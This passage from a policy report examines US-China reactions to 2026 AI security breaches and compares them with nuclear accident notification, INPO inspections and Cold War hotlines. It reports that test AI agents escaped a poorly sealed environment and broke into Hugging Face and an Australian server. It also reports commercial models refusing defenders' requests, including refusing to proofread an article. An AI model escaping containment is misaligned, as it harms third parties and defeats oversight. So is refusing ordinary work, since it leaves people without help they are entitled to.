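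The remedy drew the most objections. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, pointed out to Global Times that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow it down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research organisation based in New York, raised the difficulty more neutrally in an NPR report carried by KPBS. She asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety but restricts China's access to computing power. Amodei might answer that it would involve verification and shared rules on a few common dangers. He told CBS that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to Shultz. This is a real offer, but it is small compared with the restrictions.

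Beijing also had reasons to distrust Anthropic itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who had called for official talks earlier that month, noted that the company competes with Chinese open models. American critics raised similar doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but observed that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. He asked why the industry should police itself. Shultz accepted the proposal for embedded evaluators and objected mainly to a company founder making foreign policy.

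Chinese reactions to the call to slow down would probably have been similar if someone other than the executives had made it. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times report, quotes Chinese experts who saw both the executives' call and American officials' refusal to slow down as attempts to contain China. If both positions count as containment, no American statement about the pace of AI could have reassured these experts. But Global Times chooses whom to interview, so its coverage is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private.

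China Daily's editorial was more conciliatory than foreign headlines about it suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a passage urging the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Less than two weeks later, China agreed to the incident channel, which did not require it to accept a slowdown or an American lead. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, similarly argued in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

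Beijing accepted the evidence of danger but not the proposed remedy. No one knows how China would have responded to a slowdown that bound both countries equally, because the US government was not offering one.

### The American case for speed

President Trump and China's Foreign Ministry both rejected the idea on September 14. Trump called the demands for government action part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

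Other officials shared the goal but spoke more mildly about the risk. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was about to lead the talks with China, said that laboratories should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi's report cites Reuters for both remarks. The summer's disclosures make Bessent's position easier to defend, because OpenAI's staff let the test behind the Hugging Face breach continue after an alarm, which is poor evidence that companies can regulate themselves.

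The argument also concerned whether individual companies could slow down on their own. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could do so if they really thought their models were dangerous. He added that customers would happily trade some performance for reliability. The employees' statement had already raised the counterargument that companies face competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise presents the problem as one that no single laboratory can solve.

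Later events partly support both sides. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, Amodei wrote in a second essay on November 30 (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). A company can therefore delay its own training by weeks, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that a company can delay by a year and stay at the frontier.

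Trump and Johnson based their case on China, and the breaches played little part in it. Daniel Remler, an American policy analyst, argued for urgency because of what the models can do, warning that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities. If he is right, restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic would delay the next such breach only briefly, and American companies would need strong models of their own to defend themselves.

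The warning is a good reason to repair software quickly and give defenders capable tools, but a weaker reason to build the next frontier model sooner. The models that got out in July belonged to the leading developer's own test programme, and a country that reaches each level of ability first will usually have the first accidents at that level. Remler's point also gives Washington a reason to talk to Beijing, because a Chinese developer's faulty test could harm American companies.

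| Who | How they saw the danger | What they wanted | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July 28 | Automated AI research may outrun human control | Tools for an international slowdown | One of the countries under pressure to race |
| Amodei, September 12 | Faster progress, and agents like those that entered Hugging Face | A slowdown within the US lead | To be held back now and, if possible, brought in later |
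| Trump, September 14 | Exaggerated | No slowdown | The competitor to beat |
| China Daily, September 14 | Real, and partly shared | Talks between the two governments | An equal that the American executives had left out |

### A Chinese model in an American investigation

Hugging Face had turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only after the safety filters of commercial models blocked its investigation. GLM-5.2's weights are public, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, so no provider could refuse Hugging Face's requests.

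Willison called it an asymmetry that the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards while the company they attacked could not get help from the same developer's public models. He partly blamed the US government, whose threats of export controls were encouraging American companies to restrict their models further. Claude Fable 5 refused even to proofread his article about the breach. He worried that limits meant to make people safer might make them less safe.

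That argument favours wider access to strong models. People who want tighter limits can cite the same episode, because a model that never refuses defenders would also help attackers. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had named an unrestricted open model as one possible source of the attack. Willison also thought users could probably remove any restrictions the Chinese models had. A more modest solution would be for American providers to approve incident responders in advance, which would have helped Hugging Face without helping its attacker.

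The case fitted a position that China's government and companies already held. Schaefer's podcast describes open models as a geopolitical stance for Beijing and estimates that about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones. According to a summary in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Global Times contrasted China's openness with Amodei's restrictions and cited Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, on China's potential to overtake the United States.

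The American debate over open models was already heated. In July, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models, and technology companies had published a letter supporting open models. Willison (2026) noted in an August 2 post that Anthropic did not sign the letter. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban on open models, but Amodei warned that they could be misused in cyberattacks and that authoritarian governments could build stronger AI than America's.

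The episode is weak evidence of cooperation, because nobody in China had to agree to help Hugging Face or even know about it. It does show that Chinese developers were supplying something useful to American security, which a complete separation of the two industries would remove.

Schaefer doubts that this openness would survive a major security incident, which she thinks is the one thing that could turn Beijing against releasing open models. Based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, she expects it would become more closed rather than share what had happened. If she is right, a Chinese breach as serious as OpenAI's could leave foreign defenders with fewer tools and no account of the cause.

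### The distillation accusation

Another dispute peaked in the same week as the essay. On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models such as Claude and GPT. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

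That reply is partly true, since distillation is fairly common in the industry, as ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) explains. But the American complaint is about permission and scale. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories broke its rules to extract abilities from its models, and the charge stands even if distillation is common. However, the charge does not establish how much of Chinese progress came from copying. Schaefer reports that China has since countered that banning distillation is itself an unfair trade practice.

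The dispute over distillation began before the security breaches. The Trump administration was calling large-scale Chinese distillation "adversarial" in the spring and threatening sanctions by July. OpenAI's disclosure concerned an accident and mostly incriminated OpenAI, whereas the advisory accused Chinese companies of deliberate wrongdoing. Chinese officials could not accept that accusation without admitting that part of their industry's success was improper.

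Distillation also matters to Amodei's plan, because every ability that a Chinese company copies shortens the American lead and so reduces the time available for slowing down. In the same essay, he asked for both restraint and a crackdown on distillation. The disputes then merged. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that Washington seeks "technological hegemony in AI", while KPBS reports the ministry's very similar charge of monopoly as a reply to the advisory. In between, on September 11, another Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, had rejected an Anthropic report about activities with alleged links to China. Amodei's company had therefore already accused Beijing twice when he asked it to consider pacing.

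### Disclosure, demands and older rivalry

The demands that angered Beijing predate the breaches. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to a US Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic that advanced chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up. The company had already barred Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world from using its models. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is ‘crazy’*. In May, Anthropic published a long paper on preserving the American lead in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* notes that the company used the paper to complain about chip smuggling and Chinese access to foreign data centres.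 Both complaints came up again in September.

The call for restraint changed much more. Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense as recently as 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about their risks. He now named the Hugging Face breach as one of two things that had changed his mind. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside evaluators. The disclosures plausibly contributed to this, as did faster progress and pressure from employees such as Coxon. There is less evidence that the disclosures persuaded anyone to race. Most of the Americans who argued for speed in September gave reasons that would have applied without them.

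The timing of China's replies suggests that the essay's demands angered officials more than the disclosed breaches did. The angriest official responses came within two days of the essay and more than seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. Officials attacked the passages on chips, the American lead and China's exclusion, but not the account of the breaches. The essay cannot explain all of the anger, because both governments were also taking positions before the summit on September 24 and the distillation advisory was less than a week old. But if the breaches had been the main grievance, Chinese officials would probably have responded this angrily earlier in the summer.

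Chen's warning is the best evidence that the disclosures increased fear in Beijing, but even this evidence is uncertain. Anthropic's April announcement that Mythos could find unknown software flaws would have been enough to prompt the warning.

Amodei kept safety rules and chip controls together in his plan. His essay of November 30 proposed, among other rules, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If such waits delayed the next model, two of 90 days would use up a six-month lead unless China also waited. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answered that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to slow China, and that he backed three bills on chip controls. American legislators could adopt the safety rules without the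 chip bills, but Chinese officials first encountered the two as a single package and would still have to be persuaded that they were separate.

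## Civil nuclear accidents and the duty to notify

The nuclear power industry has two long-standing arrangements for sharing information about accidents and safety problems, neither of which began with a voluntary admission. American reactor operators agreed to inspect one another after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After the much worse Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Cold War powers agreed to warn other countries when radioactive material might cross a border.

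### Why reactor operators let other companies inspect them

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

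Little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island, but the utilities reacted quickly. Their chief executives set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, before the president's commission on the accident published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO inspects each American plant about every two years, and its teams include engineers on loan from other utilities. It expected to borrow about 650 people for short visits in 2025, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*.

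The companies accepted this mainly because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one executive told Claims Journal (2010). The Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor operators to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the owner's own insurance. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were in effect insuring one another. It also helped that most utilities in 1979 sold power in separate territories, so they rarely lost customers by showing a fault to another company's engineers.

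Confidentiality made it safer to be candid. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), members may not share inspection reports outside their own company or use INPO's information for commercial advantage, and they avoid bringing its documents into lawsuits. Inspectors privately tell each plant's chief executive its grade, from 1 (excellent) to 5. But Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* says the executives also see one another's grades at a conference. A manager with a bad grade is therefore embarrassed in front of peers but doesn't have to face the press.

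Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to care about their grades. The industry's mutual insurer may read the inspection reports, and a utility that INPO suspended would have trouble getting cover. By 2007, INPO had never had to suspend a utility.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up the system. INPO does not send the NRC its results for individual plants, although it encourages the plants to make them available. But if INPO finds a defect that federal rules require someone to report, it must make sure the NRC receives the report. This is relevant to the dispute over AI reporting because the Frontier Model Forum wants voluntary sharing kept separate from mandatory reports. INPO has combined the two for decades by keeping its assessments private but not the reportable defects.

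In the early 1980s, a typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. INPO published these figures, and it was not solely responsible for the improvement, since regulation also tightened and owners lose money whenever a plant shuts down. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, but the damage had built up over years at a plant that INPO inspected.

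New reactor companies have been slower to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Most of the new companies have never built a reactor, so they have less to lose from someone else's accident than the utilities had in 1979.

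### Three days in April

At 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, April 26, 1986, a power surge during an electrical test destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on Sunday afternoon, but they made no public statement and did not warn other countries.

On Monday morning, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Managers first suspected a leak at their own plant and sent workers home. Other Scandinavian stations then recorded similar radiation, and the winds and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who denied knowing of an accident. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a short statement that reported an accident at Chernobyl and damage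 to a reactor but did not mention a release of radiation.

The Soviet government probably disclosed the accident that evening because Sweden had already detected the fallout. When a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals in 1957, the fallout stayed inside the country, and Moscow did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

The Soviet Union then became more open. On May 9, Soviet officials told Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that they would share information about the accident. In late August, Soviet scientists presented their account in Vienna to more than 500 experts from 62 countries. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the visitors welcomed the "frank and open" presentation and generally felt the meeting had exceeded expectations.

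On September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. One requires early notification of nuclear accidents. The other lets a country ask for help in a nuclear emergency but does not oblige anyone to provide it. The United States, the Soviet Union and China signed both.

The IAEA had already drawn up schemes for notification and emergency response before the Soviet scientists spoke in August, as Gittus (1986), in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, noted from Blix's opening speech. The September conventions were therefore mainly a response to the accident and to the silence in April, rather than to Soviet candour in August. The August meeting may have made them easier to adopt, as may the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already seeking better relations with the West.

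### The account that left out the control rods

The Vienna account was much fuller than the television statement, but it omitted a serious flaw. The Soviet experts blamed the accident largely on operators who broke the rules while running a reactor that was unstable at low power. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety found this explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives. Its 1986 report attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with reactor features that made their effects worse.

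Six years later, the group revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The most important change concerned the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. A length of graphite hung beneath each rod. When an operator raised the rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rod started to come down again, the graphite displaced that water and briefly sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. An emergency shutdown with nearly all the rods raised, as they were that night, could therefore cause a power surge. The group now thought this had probably been decisive, although it could not be certain.

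Soviet engineers had found the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect abroad in 1987. It is less clear how many of the delegates in Vienna in 1986 had known about it.

Several of the operators' supposed violations also turned out to be within the rules. The 1986 report stated that safety rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat. Soviet experts had told the group this in conversation, but no such rule existed. The operators had also switched off the emergency cooling system, but the regulations allowed this with the chief engineer's permission, which they had. The group still thought the operators had made serious mistakes, above all by improvising changes to the test when the reactor was already in a poor state.

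The Soviet delegation blamed the operators but also told the meeting of major design deficiencies, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported at the time. Western experts could also draw their own conclusions. Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that "the designer failed", and a British study had judged the reactor type unacceptable in 1977. The Soviets therefore disclosed weaknesses that outsiders partly knew about but left out one that was unknown to them.

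The data in that account helped expose the omission. Western analysts had trouble reproducing the speed of the surge from the Soviet figures, so they looked for something else that could have contributed and suggested the control rods. A partial admission that misleads people about the cause can therefore still help them correct the mistake later, if it includes measurements as well as conclusions.

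The omission probably did limited damage outside the Soviet Union, because no other country ran this type of reactor. A similar omission about AI could do more harm. If Anthropic had attributed its breaches only to its models' misbehaviour, without mentioning the faulty test set-up at Irregular, Meta would have had less reason to check its own tests.

The worst failures of communication had been inside the Soviet Union. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's had revealed major weaknesses, but the Chernobyl staff did not know its causes. Soviet plants had also not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, although those were public.

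### What the notification convention requires

The duty to notify is fairly narrow. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify when radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect radiological safety in another country. The duty covers any reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste facilities, the transport of nuclear fuel and waste, and some uses of radioactive materials. Reporting other accidents, including those involving nuclear weapons, is voluntary.

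The state must then notify the IAEA and every country that the release may affect "forthwith", giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must promptly follow with further details, including the facility, the "assumed or established" cause, the make-up and height of the release, its expected course, the weather, radiation measurements, and any steps to protect people nearby. The state need send only what it knows at the time, but must add to it as the emergency develops.

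These rules would have improved OpenAI's handling of the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

| Point | The 1986 convention | The Medicare portal breach |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may affect another country | An American company's agent ran commands on an Australian server |
| Who must act | The state, including for accidents at private companies | No US federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell Washington |
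| Speed | "Forthwith" | About 29 days after OpenAI found the breach |
| Uncertain facts | Send what is known, then update | OpenAI waited for more facts |
| Contacts | A contact point in each country, available continuously | A public tip-off address, where staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later |

The convention's rule about private companies makes it a closer precedent for AI than the 1987 centres for exchanging notices about nuclear arms. But unlike reactor operators, AI developers in the United States mostly do not need licences or answer to regulators.

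The convention also lets the state that had the accident judge whether the release could matter abroad, because it sets no radiation threshold. It sets no deadline in hours, contains no penalties, and lets countries opt out of binding dispute settlement. Its purpose is to let neighbours protect themselves, which does not require a full technical explanation. A government could have met most of the duty in 1986 by giving operator error as the "assumed" cause.

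The convention entered into force on October 27, 1986, and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Few accidents since then have seriously tested it. The explosions at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011 were on television, so nobody needed a formal notice to learn of them. A better test came in the autumn of 2017, when stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The measurements indicated a source in the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state has accepted responsibility. The amounts over most of Europe were too small to harm health, so even a state that knew it was the source could have argued that it had no duty to report.

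### Operators from both blocs

Notification helps neighbouring countries decide when to keep people indoors, but it does not fix faults in a reactor, such as in its control rods. To work on those, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow in May 1989 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which extended the INPO model to the rest of the world. According to *Our History*, a page about INPO's past, the industry's leaders set aside "competitive and regional differences" because they saw safety as a common interest.

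WANO sends international teams to inspect nuclear plants, and at American plants its reviews now alternate with INPO's. WANO's members are operators, not governments, so American engineers could discuss equipment at Soviet plants without a treaty. But it took three years to set up after Chernobyl, which killed 31 workers and emergency staff in its first months and forced 135,000 people from their homes. The AI breaches of 2026 caused no comparable harm, so rival AI companies are under much less pressure to build a similar organization. Three Mile Island shows that such pressure can arise without deaths if each company expects to pay for another's accident.

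### How far the analogy holds for AI

Fallout can reveal a nuclear accident to other countries and help them trace its source, so a government that expects to be found out gains little by delaying disclosure. AI intrusions rarely leave such visible evidence, and several of the victims in 2026 noticed nothing. The closest equivalent to fallout was the OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence, which a more careful attacker would not have left behind. A duty to notify others of AI incidents would therefore depend much more on developers' honesty and monitoring than the nuclear convention depends on governments' honesty.

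The small number of nuclear plants also helps. The United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites when *Oil & Gas Journal* described INPO's inspections, and nobody can quickly copy or move a reactor. There are even fewer frontier developers than American nuclear utilities, so inspecting the companies is feasible. But huge numbers of copies of their models are running, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. The nuclear convention exists for accidents that may happen once in a decade, whereas OpenAI alone had contacted more than 100 organisations by October. An AI convention would need a way to handle minor cases in bulk, or officials might miss the serious ones.

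AI developers do not share liability for one another's incidents. OpenAI does not pay when a Meta model breaks into a company, and no mutual insurer reads both developers' test records. Developers do share some of the political consequences, since the FTC subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic and new laws would bind their competitors too. American developers therefore have some reason to care about one another's mistakes. Chinese developers have less, because a scandal at an American company could win them customers.

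Competition is the biggest difference between the nuclear power and AI industries. A Soviet power station could not take customers from an American one, so an American utility lost nothing by making Soviet reactors safer. It also stood to lose a great deal from a second Chernobyl. American and Chinese AI companies compete for many of the same users, and their governments want the technology for military advantage. A rival may also learn how to attack from the details of a breach, whereas advice on shutting down a power reactor safely has little military use.

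INPO's later history is somewhat encouraging, because American utilities kept sharing safety information after deregulation put some of them in competition with one another. But by then they had been inspecting each other's plants for years and had seen the benefits, whereas AI developers would have to start while already competing.

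## Military accidents and hotlines between rivals

The American and Soviet armed forces, unlike the two countries' reactor operators, were preparing to fight each other. Even so, between 1971 and 1987 their governments signed three agreements meant to stop an accident from starting a war. The agreements covered faults, collisions and misread signals, which both sides wanted to avoid despite their distrust. They did not limit how many weapons either side could build.

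### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

During the arms limitation talks that began in 1969, the American and Soviet delegations found that they both feared accidental war. A technical fault or an unauthorised act might set off a nuclear weapon, and the other side might mistake the explosion for an attack. One working group drafted rules for exchanging information after a nuclear incident. Another worked on improving the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

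The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (text from the U.S. Department of State) on September 30, 1971. Each must notify the other immediately if an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation, or if warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. This duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline, which the two countries reserve for their leaders.

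The agreement also lets either government ask about an unexplained nuclear incident without first deciding who caused it. The same rule would suit AI intrusions that nobody has yet traced.

There are few public examples of either side invoking the accident clause, so nobody outside the two governments can say much about how well it works. The duty to announce launches has a better record. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, judge modest launch-notification agreements durable and successful, even as the United States and Russia face having no nuclear arms control between them for the first time since 1972. A launch is easier to report than an accident because the government schedules it and has no failure to admit.

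### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other with low passes, mock attacks and deliberate bumping. In 1967, their warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks the collisions themselves were probably accidental. They did little more than dent the ships, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that future orders to American captains include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, head of the Soviet navy, replied that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if ships started shooting whenever they collided.

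The United States proposed talks with the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea in March 1968. Two months later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. The Soviet Union did not accept the invitation until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Once the talks began, the two naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two countries signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

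Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out the rules, which require ships to keep well clear of each other and signal with agreed codes. They must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Each side must warn sailors and pilots in advance of dangerous activities on the high seas. Complaints go from navy to navy, usually through the naval attaché in the other capital, and officers from both navies review the year's incidents at an annual meeting.

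Within two years of the agreement, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident. But relations between the two governments were also improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline.

Individual complaints are better evidence, because an observer can see what changed afterwards. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped. Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that the US Navy had also changed its own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their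 bombers.

The annual review also went ahead despite a crisis. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around one American ship. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that a delay could let the Soviets claim that Washington had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went but declined the lavish social programme outside Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

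That remark helps explain why the meetings lasted. Captain Edward Melanson, an American delegate, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly because it gave the navy a relationship with the US Navy that the rest of the Soviet armed forces lacked. Soviet admirals therefore had their own reason to protect the agreement.

The agreement could not stop a collision that a government had ordered. In 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage off Crimea. But four months later, the admirals discussed the episode frankly at their annual meeting, and their recommendations led to a political settlement the following year.

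### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

By 1983, the two countries had a hotline for their leaders and a sea agreement for their navies. That year, a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed adding centres in both capitals to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Two events that autumn showed why the centres might be useful. On September 26, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November, Soviet forces raised their readiness because Moscow misread a NATO exercise. Washington did not understand how frightened Soviet leaders had been until American intelligence agencies studied the period thoroughly in 1990, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023).

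The senators wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. The Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrow role, and the agreement of September 15, 1987 mostly limited the centres to passing on notices required by other agreements, starting with notices of missile launches. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* says they have no crisis-management role. The American centre is in the State Department, and its counterpart is in the defence ministry in Moscow. Duty staff, not leaders, exchange written messages in agreed formats and test the line every two hours.

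The centres' narrow role made them easy to extend. They exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, and later more than 25,000 under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that message counts do not prove the centres reduced the risk of war, and that there is little public evidence either way. They rely mainly on two episodes.

On September 11, 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow, and the United States then put its forces on high alert. A senior official used the centre to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norway told Russia's foreign ministry about a research rocket in advance, but the notice never reached the crews watching the radar. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert while he and his commanders considered how to respond. Gottemoeller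 and Zhukov think a message through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This seems likely because the centre was part of the defence ministry, but nobody can test it. OpenAI's email to Australia stalled much as Norway's notice did.

The line kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year the American centre sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891, about as many as in earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and Washington alone kept sending notices until June, hoping Moscow would return. Most of the treaty traffic stopped for political reasons, but the test messages and launch notices continued.

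The centres' cybersecurity record is less promising. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use them for questions about cyber incidents too. Figures from the American centre show 26 cybersecurity messages from 2017 to 2022, including those with other countries, compared with almost 12,900 notices under New START. The treaty listed what each side had to report, so staff could send a notice without asking anyone's permission. An official usually has to decide whether a cyber incident is worth raising, and then whether to admit something or ask an awkward question. An AI incident channel would face the same difficulty unless the two governments agreed on a similarly exact list of what to report.

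### Sharing the idea of a lock

Rivals can also help each other prevent accidents. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so the United States had reason to want similar locks on Soviet weapons. But explaining the locks in detail might have helped the Soviets get past them.

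In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions on whether to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that sharing depends on how complex the technology is. If a safeguard is simple, a rival's engineers can build their own version once they know the idea. A complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by working together and can't fully write down. Passing that on takes long, close contact, in which each side may reveal more than it intended, so the scientists need to trust each other first.

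American officials could tell the Soviets about coded locks without handing over a design. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, while the wiring stayed secret. Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the warhead, so explaining the lock would also have revealed something about the bomb.

In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists got to know each other through joint work and then cooperated on warhead safety. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories were newer and collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of nuclear espionage. The United States did not share its locks with China. Ding's theory fits this contrast, but so does a simpler explanation. Washington was on good terms with Moscow in the 1990s and worried about loose Russian weapons, while its relations with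 Beijing were worsening. With four cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from that of politics.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. It warns that helping make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and suggests that risk management procedures or incident reporting might be safer subjects than technical help. This is probably true of a short incident notice, but less so of a full report. Some of the lessons of July 2026, such as sealing a test environment properly, are as simple as the idea of a lock. Advice on training a model not to break out would be much more sensitive because it would describe part of a developer's training methods.

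RAND also stresses that later cooperation is easier when experts already know each other. The United States and China have fewer such contacts than they once did. Ten years ago they jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but their official cooperation on the subject has since lapsed, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Non-government experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission.

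### Unanswered calls to Beijing

In January 1998, the American and Chinese defence departments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It mainly set up meetings to discuss safety and, unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, did not set detailed rules for captains and pilots.

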